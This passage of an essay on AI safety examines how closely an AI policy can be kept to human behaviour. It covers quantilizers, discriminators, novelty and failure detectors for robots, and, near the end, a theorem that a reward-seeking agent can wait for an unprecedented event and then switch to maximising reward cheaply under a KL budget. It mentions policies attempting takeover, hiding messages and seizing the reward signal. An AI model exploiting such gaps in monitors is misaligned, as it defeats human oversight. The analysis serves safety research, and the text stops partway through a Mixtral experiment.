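A sufficiently strict form of closeness gives a guarantee whatever the policy's aims are. Suppose the policy is never more than k times as likely as the reference to do any particular thing x, and let h(x) ≥ 0 be the harm that x causes. Then p_policy(x) ≤ k × p_ref(x) for every x. Multiplying by h(x) and adding up gives

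Σ p_policy(x) h(x) ≤ k × Σ p_ref(x) h(x).

The policy's expected harm is at most k times that of the human reference distribution. If humans cause a certain harm in one action in a million and k is 100, the policy causes it in at most one action in 10,000. The limit applies to every action, so nobody has to list the harmful ones in advance.

Taylor designed a decision rule, the quantilizer, that meets this condition. It ranks the actions in a reference distribution by estimated reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal result that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference distribution. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's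 work, choosing from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the reference, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

Suppose the company has 10,000 recordings of drives to the airport, and in the fastest one the driver ran a red light. A policy that copies a random recording repeats this once in 10,000 drives on average. A quantilizer that picks at random from the fastest 1% repeats it once in 100, and a policy that always copies the fastest drive repeats it every time.

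Best-of-N sampling has a similar limit. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N proposals, so selection makes it at most N times as likely. The earlier example of 100 filtered proposals came close to this maximum. Quantilizing picks higher-ranked actions on average under the same limit. With a limit of 100, a quantilizer's choice ranks on average at the 99.5th percentile of the reference, compared with the 99.0th for the best of 100 proposals.

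### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee treats harm as a quantity that can't be negative, so it can fail if the estimated reward leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose 1% of human actions have a hidden harm of 1,000, and another 1% have a hidden benefit of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only from the harmful actions. Carey proves that if hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

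Even when the hidden effects are all harmful, quantilizing may not be worthwhile. If the reference has an average hidden loss of L, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average estimated reward minus L/q. Suppose L is 0.5, the demonstrations have an average estimated reward of 10, and the top tenth (q = 0.1) average 13. The quantilizer then guarantees a true performance of only 8, compared with 9.5 for imitation. The top tenth would have to average more than 14.5 to give the quantilizer the better guarantee. In the forum post *when to use quantilization*, Carey notes that imitation is the best choice for many reward functions.

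Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by cloning only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. In each task, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy did badly by the true measure. On Hopper, where the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward, that policy leaned over and fell. The quantilizers avoided the worst of these failures, but overall they weren't clearly better than imitating all the demonstrations. The strictest one (q = 0.01) did much better than full imitation on Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on a driving task and on video pinball. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied, but it had just 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% gave only about four games to learn from.

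Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster happens only if a policy makes the same choice ten times in a row, and humans make that choice one time in ten, independently each time. Humans would then cause the disaster with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make that choice every time, and so cause the disaster, without breaking its limit on any single decision. Designers can avoid this by applying the limit to whole runs, but then they need enough recorded runs to rank.

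A discriminator could in theory enforce the limit, since its log-odds estimate the log of the density ratio. With equal numbers of samples, a ratio of 100 corresponds to D = 1/101, so a filter could block every action with a lower D. If the policy resamples until a proposal passes, and half of them pass, the limit doubles to 200. But the discriminator's estimate has to be right for each rare and harmful action, and it has the fewest samples of those.

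The reference also has to be the humans' real behaviour. A model trained on recordings may give too much probability to things no human would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines this weakness for reward-seeking policies.

### Why average resemblance is weaker

Adversarial training reduces an average difference between the policy and the reference distribution, but it doesn't limit the largest density ratio. A rare catastrophe barely affects the average. Suppose careful drivers do something catastrophic in one decision in a billion, while the policy does it in one in a million and otherwise drives exactly as they do. The policy is a thousand times as likely to do it, but the average difference is still tiny.

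| Measure of difference | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest difference in the probability of any event | 0.000001 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0000003 |
| KL divergence, policy to reference | 0.000006 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.001 |
| Largest density ratio | 1,000 |

GAIL's objective would be less than one millionth above its minimum, far too little to notice amid the noise of training. But at ten decisions a second, the car would do something catastrophic about once every 28 hours of driving.

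A policy can stay within a limit on average divergence and still cause catastrophes far more often than the drivers do. If the policy otherwise matches the drivers, a limit of 0.01 nats on the KL divergence would allow a catastrophe in about one decision in 1,250. Chi-squared divergence is stricter, but even a limit of 0.001, the value in the table, allows catastrophes 1,000 times as often as the drivers cause them.

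Ordinary samples probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. A sample of 10,000 of the policy's decisions has a 1% chance of including a catastrophe, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 3 million. Showing that the drivers cause a catastrophe in at most one in a billion decisions would take about 3 billion of their decisions without a catastrophe, or some 83,000 hours of recordings.

The argument from indistinguishability has a serious gap. People might not recognise a policy that has a one-in-a-million tendency to attempt to take over the world, because nearly all of its behaviour would be normal. They would easily recognise only the attempt itself as something no normal human does. The gap also includes harms that a discriminator can't recognise at all, such as hidden messages.

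Searching for failures is more efficient than sampling at random. In Christiano's scheme on Arbital, an adversarial system can request human review when it detects a likely mistake by the policy. If that system could predict catastrophes well enough to raise their share of the reviewed decisions from one in a million to one in 1,000, about 3,000 reviews would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

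### Harm in the reference, and the limits of human ability

The bound of one in 10,000 depends on humans causing the harm only once in a million actions. If they cause it once in 1,000, k = 100 allows it in one action in ten. The human rate may also be hard to measure in the situations that matter most, because few people have had the power or speed that an advanced AI system might have. And a policy acts far more often than one person does. At the bound of one in 10,000, a system that made a million decisions a day would cause harm 100 times daily.

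Designers can choose their demonstrators carefully and remove harmful recordings. With a language model, they can also prompt it to act as a good person would. Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a prompt that tells the model it is a good person who wants to do a certain task. But the model might imitate someone who only thinks they are good, which would fit the prompt just as well.

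A limit on the density ratio also excludes useful actions. The policy can't take an action that no human would ever take, however beneficial, and it can take actions that humans take very rarely only somewhat more often than humans do.

One way to get better results is to condition on success, which means sampling only from the cases where the reference succeeds. The cost is easy to calculate:

probability of harm given success ≤ (probability of harm) / (probability of success).

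If the probability of harm is one in a million and the probability of success is one in 100, the bound is one in 10,000, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If the probability of success is also one in a million, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Conditioning is therefore reassuring only for tasks at which humans succeed much more often than they cause disasters, which excludes problems that no expert has been able to solve.

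Jermyn similarly concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. Asking a model for extremely rare successes might lead it to imitate a brilliant biologist on their best day, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one, since the training text makes both possible. The method also needs a lot of compute, because finding a one-in-a-million answer takes about a million attempts.

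A commenter proposed raising the standard gradually by feeding the model's outputs back into its training data and asking for somewhat better results each round. This might avoid a sudden jump to inhuman behaviour. But if each round keeps the top 10% of the previous round's outputs, six rounds keep one output in a million, and the guarantee is as weak as if the designers had asked for one-in-a-million outputs at the start.

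Giving the demonstrator more time is more promising, because it improves the reference distribution without raising k. In Christiano's scheme, the human can study the situation and consult AI assistants before choosing an action. The policy then learns to do quickly what a well-informed person would do after long thought. These demonstrations take a lot of human time, and faults in the assistants' advice can carry over into the reference distribution.

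According to Carey's forum post, methods that imitate human reasoning, such as emulating a brain or dividing a question among many people, can basically make thinking faster but not better. This leaves a ceiling on capability, but it may be fairly high, since a policy that did a year of an expert's work in an hour would be far more capable than any expert working against a deadline.

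## How does a discriminator fail in situations absent from training?

A discriminator can enforce a limit on the density ratio only where its estimate of that ratio is right, and training checks the estimate only at the samples. Suppose neither the careful drivers nor the policy ever met a flooded road. A discriminator that outputs 0.99 for driving into the water can then have the same training loss as one that outputs 0.01. Which one the company gets depends on the network's design, its random starting weights and any shortcut features it learned on dry roads. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't help to tell them apart, because those recordings contain no floods either.

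This kind of extrapolation can cause three failures. In a false acceptance, the discriminator passes a harmful action, perhaps because deep water looks like an ordinary wet road. In a false rejection, it blocks a sensible response to something new, such as reversing out of the flooded street, because careful drivers rarely reverse on a main road. In drift, the policy moves into situations that the discriminator has never scored before, where a high score no longer means that the behaviour resembles the drivers'.

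Drift is most dangerous when the discriminator supplies a reward, because the policy then moves towards whatever scores highest. The student language model drifted this way when it was trained against a frozen discriminator, and its answers grew to 1,300 tokens. Continued training usually corrects the score, but this correction stops once the car is in use and both networks are frozen.

### An ideal discriminator that misleads

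Even a perfect estimate of the density ratio can give a bad verdict. Let x be the car's distance to the right of the drivers' usual line, in units of 30 centimetres. The drivers' positions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The half-trained policy keeps too far to the right, and its positions follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The densities are proportional to e^(−x²/2) and e^(−(x − 2)²/2), so the log-odds for the reference are

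log(p_ref / p_policy) = (x − 2)²/2 − x²/2 = 2 − 2x.

| x | Position | Drivers' density | Policy's density | Log-odds | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 m to the right | 8 × 10^−23 | 5 × 10^−15 | −18 | 0.00000002 |
| 2 | 60 cm to the right | 0.054 | 0.40 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 30 cm to the right | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Usual line | 0.40 | 0.054 | 2 | 0.88 |
| −3 | 90 cm to the left | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 | 8 | 0.9997 |
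| −10 | 3 m to the left | 8 × 10^−23 | 2 × 10^−32 | 22 | 0.9999999997 |

Traffic in this country drives on the right, so a car three metres to the left is in the oncoming lane. The drivers would be there about once in 10^23 observations, yet the discriminator assigns a probability close to 1 that they were driving. That is much higher than the probability it assigns when the car is on their usual line.

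The discriminator's output is correct as a comparison between the drivers and the policy. If one of them put the car in the oncoming lane, it was almost certainly the drivers, because the policy would do so about 3.6 billion times less often. But a broken steering sensor is a much more likely explanation than either. D can't represent that possibility because it only compares the two sources and doesn't measure novelty.

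The same discriminator also wrongly rejects some behaviour. Suppose the car pulls three metres to the right, onto the hard shoulder, to let an ambulance past. The log-odds are −18, so any sensible cut-off would block the manoeuvre.

This discriminator would be even worse as a frozen reward. GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), gives 2.1 for the usual line and 22 for the oncoming lane, and the reward keeps growing further to the left. A bounded reward such as 2D − 1 narrows the gap to 0.76 against 1.00 but still favours the oncoming lane. Retraining the discriminator would fix this particular error. If the policy moved to a mean of −10, the ideal log-odds would become 10x + 50, which is −50 for the oncoming lane, down from 22.

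### What generalised from four demonstrations

Extrapolation can also succeed. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, used four demonstrations to train a simulated car to reach a point about 14 metres away. Training runs began inside a 1-by-1-metre square. The test runs began anywhere in a 40-by-40-metre square, with the car facing in a random direction.

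The method, MPAIL, keeps using the discriminator after training. At every step, a planner samples many sequences of actions and predicts where each would lead, using a simple model of how cars move. It scores the predicted movements by the discriminator's log-odds, then adds a learned estimate of the reward beyond the end of the plan. The car carries out the first action favoured by the best plans, and the planner starts again. Each plan could cover at most 3 metres, although the whole drive could be 15 times as long.

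The planner handled far more of the unfamiliar starting positions than GAIL's policy. Many cars driven by GAIL's policy or a behaviour-cloned one started near the demonstrated route and never left the area, often just because they started facing away from the goal. MPAIL also beat both policies when it learned its model of the car's motion during training, though with the learned model it took longer routes from distant starts, probably because that model was extrapolating too.

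So the learned reward and value estimate generalised, while the policy networks mostly didn't. The task was favourable, though, because the true reward depended only on the distance to one point. A learned score that rises towards the demonstrated route will therefore lead the car roughly the right way from almost anywhere. On the two-lane road, a score that keeps rising in one direction leads the car into oncoming traffic. The experiment doesn't show how to tell in advance which kind of task a designer has.

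Han and colleagues then tested the methods on a small real car after training them in simulation with a single recorded demonstration. Over its best five laps, GAIL's policy was on average 0.56 metres from the demonstrated path, and MPAIL was 0.17 metres from it. A third system kept the reward and value estimate from GAIL's training but replaced the policy with a hand-tuned planner, and its average error was 0.37 metres. Replacing only the policy therefore cut the error by a third, which makes this the most informative comparison.

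The discriminator's scores on the real data were between −0.022 and −0.018, so D was within about half a percentage point of 1/2. A planner can still rank plans by such small differences, but a filter with a fixed cut-off could hardly use them.

### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector scores how unusual something is compared with familiar data, without using a second source. On the two-lane road, a detector could flag any position more than four units from the drivers' average. It would catch the oncoming lane immediately and wrongly flag about one ordinary position in 16,000. But it would also flag the hard shoulder, so it would prevent the false acceptance but not the false rejection.

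The detector is this simple only because the drivers' density is known. For camera images, a model has to learn the density, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) notes that popular generative models can give unfamiliar data a higher density than familiar data. High-dimensional geometry makes this less surprising. In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 32 units from it. If images followed this distribution, the average image would score as more typical than any real one.

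Robotics researchers have tested novelty detectors as run-time alarms for imitation policies. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained their detectors only on successful behaviour. One detector used random network distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed random network on familiar data. Its errors are larger on unfamiliar data, so their size serves as the novelty score. The most consistent detector, logpZO, learned to turn familiar observations into standard random noise and flagged observations whose output did not resemble that noise.

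Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which uses the scores from a set of successful runs to choose a threshold that at most a chosen share of new successful runs, say 5%, will set off. This guarantee holds only if the new runs come from the same conditions as the old ones, so it does not cover unfamiliar situations.

With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, so guessing gives 50%. These averages slightly overstate the accuracy a designer could expect, since the designer wouldn't know beforehand which score would do best.

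The detectors had most trouble with false rejection. A robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey towels received a green one, and another had to fold a crumpled towel while a blue spatula lay beside it. With thresholds from the familiar conditions, most of the detectors did worse on these tasks, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that many of those successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Thresholds based on successful runs in the changed conditions worked better, but the conditions are no longer new once those runs have been collected.

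### Detectors that learn from failures

*SAFE* (2025) argues that an unseen task shouldn't count as a failure. It studies vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models succeed on roughly 30 to 60% of attempts at tasks they never trained on, so an alarm on every new task would stop many successful runs. SAFE instead trains a small classifier on the policy's internal activity during successful and failed runs. This relies on failures producing similar internal activity across tasks.

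*SAFE* mainly measures the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, for which guessing gives 50%. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, the simpler version of SAFE scored 81.4% on familiar tasks and 78.0% on unseen ones. The logpZO score fell from 79.7% to 71.0%, and random network distillation from 74.6% to 66.0%. In this comparison those two methods also had access to failed runs, so the drop isn't due to a lack of failure data. *SAFE* attributes the drop to overfitting to the training tasks.

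An alarm also has to come early enough. SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, even the normal opening moves. The detector in *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) first trained on crude signs of trouble, such as a frozen arm, and then on labels from people who marked when each selected run first went wrong. It trained on three tasks and was tested on seven unseen ones. With the policy π0, it separated bad moments from normal ones on the unseen tasks with a score of 90.5%, against 76.6% for SAFE. With OpenVLA, it scored 63.0%, slightly below SAFE's 64.7%, and it did no better than chance at separating failed runs from successful ones.

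The strictest test counts an alarm only if it comes no later than the mistake. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) evaluate their detector, VLA-TuG, this way. VLA-TuG learns from the part of each failed run that precedes the failure. They measure the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of each run would score 20%. The table compares VLA-TuG with a version of SAFE and with a distance score, which checks whether the policy's internal activity is closer to that of past failures or past successes.

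| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar | VLA-TuG, unseen | SAFE, familiar | SAFE, unseen | Distance, familiar | Distance, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten household tasks, policy π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 34.9 | 85.7 | 40.2 |
| Ten household tasks, policy GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 51.2 | 70.7 | 29.2 |
| New task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 | 69.6 | 30.6 |
| New combination of known elements | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 | 64.4 | 22.3 |
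| New skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 | 43.0 | 19.6 |

Every detector gets much worse on unseen tasks. In the new-skill test, the distance score scores best of the three on familiar tasks, at 71.2, but does worse than random alarms on the unseen skills. Like the discriminator on the two-lane road, it compares two sets of samples, and a new skill can be far from both. VLA-TuG does best on the unseen skills, but on the real robot it is only slightly better than random. FailureSpot scored between 19.6 and 44.7 on unseen tasks in the same simulated tests, so its strong results with π0 don't seem to carry over to other policies and tasks.

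False alarms are also hard to control on unseen tasks. VLA-TuG sets its threshold to meet both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If the calibration runs can't support both targets, it sets no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 test runs. On familiar tasks, both targets held whenever it set one. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86% of those runs, depending on how strict the target was. Two older methods, which always set a threshold, met it in at most 21%. Part of that gap may exist because VLA-TuG set no threshold in the hardest cases.

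Declining is useful to a designer before deployment because it shows that the detector can't deliver the requested rates. It doesn't warn of a later flood, because the decision depends only on the calibration runs.

Computing time is a minor part of the delay. VLA-TuG adds 0.12 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond policy step. The signs of failure may instead appear late. Xu and colleagues tested a method that measures disagreement between a policy's successive plans, and its alarms typically came after a successful run would have finished.

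### Combining signals

Two recent detectors monitor both the policy's inputs and its actions, but combine these signals differently. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm only if the observations are unusual and the policy's proposed actions are uncertain, both for some time. A robot that handles a green towel confidently would therefore set off no alarm, which addresses false rejection. The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm if either the policy's internal features are unusual or its successive plans are inconsistent.

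If two signals each appear independently in 80% of failures and 10% of successes, requiring both catches 64% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of successes. Accepting either catches 96% of failures but wrongly flags 19% of successes. Real signals are rarely independent, so the actual difference would usually be smaller.

Tests by Seligmann and colleagues on real robots show why a designer might still want two signals. Their measure combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. With π0.5 on a task with blocks, disagreement between plans scored 0.95 alone, unusual features 0.73 and the combination 0.81. With a different policy on a drawer task, the scores, in the same order, were 0.83, 0.90 and 0.91. The combination rarely beat both single signals by much, but it avoided the worst results. Both policies had trained on these tasks,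 however, so the scores don't measure how well the detector would do on new ones.

An alarm that requires both signals can fail on the flooded road. If the policy treats the water as a wet road, it will drive in with no uncertainty in its actions, and the alarm will stay silent however strange the images are.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same job, and designers can treat disagreement among them as a sign that a situation is unfamiliar. There is little evidence from robotics on this approach. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison because ensembles take a lot of computation to run and earlier work had found random network distillation more effective.

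The two-lane road shows how an ensemble can fail. Suppose five discriminators learn from different samples of the same two sources. Each has log-odds of zero near x = 1, with slopes between −1.8 and −2.2. In the oncoming lane, their log-odds range from 19.8 to 24.2, so all five give a D of practically 1. The members have the same form, so they extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Measuring the disagreement in log-odds instead of D would help in this case, because the spread is 0.4 on the usual line and 4.4 in the oncoming lane. Neural networks with different starting weights may also differ more from one another when they extrapolate than these straight lines do, though this isn't guaranteed. Pessimistic imitation similarly asks the demonstrator for help when plausible models of that person differ.

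### Broader negative examples

The discriminator accepted driving in the oncoming lane because it had learned to distinguish the drivers only from a policy that keeps too far to the right. Engineers can train it on other negative examples too. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) defends this approach in general, arguing that a likelihood ratio between two datasets is a principled way to detect unfamiliar data. The methods it surveys differ mainly in how they construct the second dataset.

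Suppose the engineers add random positions across the road, normally distributed around the usual line with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The table gives the ideal D for four positions, assuming equal numbers of positive and negative samples.

| Positive samples | Negative samples | Usual line | 60 cm right | Oncoming lane | Hard shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Policy | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
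| Drivers | Random positions | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drivers | Half policy, half random | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drivers, with 1% pulling over | Half policy, half random | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

With random positions alone, the discriminator detects novelty but is poor at detecting the policy's actual fault, now giving 0.58 to driving 60 centimetres too far right. With the mixture, it detects both the fault and driving in the oncoming lane. It still rejects the hard shoulder, because more negative examples can't teach a discriminator that something new is acceptable.

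Covering unfamiliar situations is harder than an example with one number per position suggests. With images, no set of random examples comes close to covering everything that might appear in front of a car. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports a test in which a discriminator learned to separate ordinary small photographs from copies with a tenth of their pixels altered. It then struggled to recognise several other kinds of unfamiliar image, as did two methods that compared density models, and according to the paper none of the three is reliable. The discriminator had evidently learned to detect altered pixels rather than unfamiliar images in general. CICERO's message filters also learned from deliberately corrupted examples, but their designers had a fairly good idea of which faults to expect.

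### Labels from the demonstrator

DAgger is the most direct remedy for drift because it collects the demonstrator's labels in the situations the policy drifts to. These labels can also broaden the reference distribution that the discriminator learns from. In the last row of the table, one reference sample in a hundred shows a driver who has pulled over. These samples are spread around the hard shoulder in the same way as the others are around the usual line, and they raise D there from practically zero to 0.25, which is above a cut-off of 0.1.

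If new labels mark pulling over for an ambulance as acceptable, then unless the discriminator's input includes the ambulance, it would also accept a car that pulls over for no reason. New labels help only if the input includes whatever made the response sensible.

Asking an expert demonstrator about every situation would take too much of their time. According to Seligmann and colleagues, some earlier systems therefore let the robot decide when to call an expert, based on the variance of an ensemble or the policy's own training loss. The expert then labels only the situations that the robot flags. If the ensemble's members all agree about the oncoming lane, even wrongly, the robot doesn't call the expert. An expert can also label a new situation only after it has come up, and for a flood or a crash it is much better if that happens in a simulator.

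### Stopping and handing over

An alarm is useful only if the system can do something safe next. *SAFE* lists stopping, backtracking and asking for help. Pausing a robot arm at a table usually delays the task by a few seconds. In one simulated example from Podolinsky and colleagues, the alarm paused an arm that was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment. A simple rule then moved the arm towards the right compartment, and the policy finished the task. They present such corrections as demonstrations and did not measure how often the corrections work.

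The detector also predicts the type of failure, so a designer could have the robot retry after a missed grasp but call a human for something riskier. On the real robot's unseen tasks, the detector's first guess was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always naming the most common type, so choosing a response from its prediction would be little better than using the same response for every failure.

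Stopping on a road can itself be dangerous. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that stopped completely on freeways before the impacts. Whatever caused those stops, a filter that brakes to a halt whenever it rejects an action would put a car in the same position. A driver approaching at 30 metres a second needs about 110 metres to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared.

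Stopping at low speed is less deadly but can still do harm. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several driverless taxis caused traffic jams in November 2026 because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the city. A few months earlier, the US road safety regulator had put pressure on developers over driverless cars that got in the way of fire engines and ambulances, as *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports. A car that blocks an ambulance delays the crew even if it stopped because it detected something unfamiliar.

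Handing over to a human avoids some of this but takes time. If a person needs ten seconds to understand the scene and take control, a car at 30 metres a second travels 300 metres in that time, so the alarm has to come that much earlier. Until the person takes over, the policy is still driving in a situation absent from its training.

A better fallback on a fast road is usually to slow down gradually and pull onto the hard shoulder. Engineers would have to test that manoeuvre separately, in as many strange conditions as they can simulate. They would also have to let it bypass the filter, because a discriminator trained only on the drivers and the policy assigns pulling over a D of 0.00000002.

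## Can a reward-seeking agent exploit what an imitation model cannot rule out?

The car on the flooded road got into an unfamiliar situation by accident, but a policy that pursues a reward could wait for one deliberately, because its discriminator would have the least information there about what the demonstrator would do. Cohen and colleagues proved in October 2024 that an idealised agent could collect nearly the maximum reward this way, however safely the demonstrator behaved. In their experiment, a language model did something similar but fairly harmless.

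### An imitation model in place of a discriminator

The agent maximises a reward while keeping its KL divergence from an imitation model within a budget. The imitation model is a program trained to predict the demonstrator's actions. The budget limits the total divergence over the agent's whole life. As with other base policies that engineers can run, this one needs no separate discriminator.

The log-odds of an ideal discriminator are log(p_model / p_agent), which designers can compute directly from the two programs. A perfect discriminator could therefore have the same weakness if its reference samples come from an imitation model, as they did in several of the ORPO experiments.

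The ideal output of a discriminator trained on the drivers' own recordings depends on the drivers' real probabilities rather than a model's estimate of them. But its actual output in an unfamiliar situation still depends on how the network extrapolates, and it won't necessarily favour simple acts. The general danger remains, because a reward-seeking policy gains from any harmful act that the discriminator fails to penalise, but the theorem's limit on the penalty for that act doesn't carry over.

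### The cost of switching to an unlikely pattern

Suppose none of the recorded drivers met a flood. A careful imitation model can't give zero probability to driving into the water, because it has no evidence that the drivers wouldn't do this. It can't exclude odder patterns either, such as "after the first flood, always take the fastest route, whatever the risk". The recordings fit this pattern as well as they fit careful driving, because the two differ only after a flood.

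Suppose the model gives the reckless pattern a weight of one in 1,000, and otherwise assigns a 1% probability to a reckless choice at each step. The agent now makes the reckless choice every time.

| Reckless choice | Model's probability for it | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.011 | 4.51 |
| Second | 0.100 | 2.30 |
| Third | 0.910 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 0.999 | 0.001 |

After three reckless choices, the model predicts a fourth with near certainty, so the agent can keep making them with almost no further penalty. The total penalty never exceeds log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the real drivers make the reckless choice 1% of the time, independently at each step, the penalty measured against them would be about 461 nats for 100 reckless choices in a row.

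In general, making a pattern of probability p certain adds log(1/p) nats of KL divergence. Ten nats is enough for a pattern with a probability of one in 22,000, and 20 nats is enough for one in 485 million. A chi-squared penalty would be much larger because it grows with 1/p.

Simple patterns are the easiest for the agent to exploit, because an imitation model that favours simple explanations gives them more weight. Cohen and colleagues argue that nearly reward-maximising behaviour is simple in this sense. "Do whatever earns the most reward" is a short instruction, though following it may take a lot of computation.

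### The theorem on novel situations

The theorem measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x or, if x is an event, recognises it. The imitation model uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. It considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, each expressed as a program, gives a program of length n a prior weight of 2^(−n), and updates the weights using the recordings.

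For any such hypothesis, one can write a second program that behaves identically until some event E happens and maximises reward from then on. If this takes Δ extra bits, the second program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the original. Both make the same predictions until E happens, so earlier data cannot change that ratio. When E first happens, roughly 2^(−Δ) of the model's total weight is therefore on reward maximisation, and switching to it incurs a penalty of at most Δ bits.

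Let U be the reward function, and let v be any value below the highest expected reward the agent could achieve from that point. Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy has an expected reward above v and satisfies

KL(policy ‖ imitation model) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) bits.

Here ξ is the probability the model gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for planning. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The last term can be small because the agent can adjust v slightly so that v × ξ has a short description. Even if ξ is around 2^(−1,000,000,000,000), writing down the exponent takes only about 40 bits plus some overhead.

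The bound does not depend on how safe the demonstrator is, but the danger also depends on assumptions about the agent and its reward. Getting near-maximal reward must require something unsafe, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and the agent must be capable enough to find that strategy. It must also be able to save its budget by copying the imitation model until E happens. No real system performs Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to compute exactly.

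The constants matter too. If the full description takes 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats, so the theorem wouldn't show that a 20-nat lifetime budget is unsafe. A limit of 0.001 nats per decision can be much looser than that budget, because it adds up to 1,000 nats over a million decisions, or 28 hours of driving. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token. But a very small lifetime budget also leaves the agent little room to improve on the imitation model.

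### Why more data helps so slowly

The bound has no term for the number of recordings. More data raises it mainly because the recordings then cover more simple events, so the simplest event they lack has a higher K(E). For example, once the recordings include floods, the agent might have to wait for the first flood with a fallen tree in it, which takes slightly longer to describe.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so it is eventually smaller than even log log log t. The proof uses the step number as the event, because every step number is new when it arrives and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

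This result covers an unlimited future, but no car will reach step 10^100. A more practical limit follows from the same idea. Describing step number t takes at most about log₂ t bits plus a small overhead, so a history 1,000 times as long raises this part of the limit by only about ten bits, or 7 nats. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

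### Close to the imitation model, far from the drivers

Even if an agent has no clever strategy for new situations, staying close to an imitation model doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the demonstrator. Suppose the drivers never enter floodwater, but the imitation model and the agent both do so 1% of the time. The divergence from the agent to the model is zero, and the divergence from the drivers to the model is only 0.01 nats. But the divergence from the agent to the drivers is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the drivers never do. Training the model on recordings reduces only the divergence from the drivers to the model. If the agent entered the water 10% of the time, its divergence to the model would still be only 0.14 nats.

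Some other measures are worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could move one percentage point of probability to the act with the highest reward, even if a perfect copy of the drivers gave that act zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any act to which the reference gives zero probability, but a Bayesian imitation model rarely gives an act zero probability.

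### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. The original Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitation model. After each of the student's replies, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

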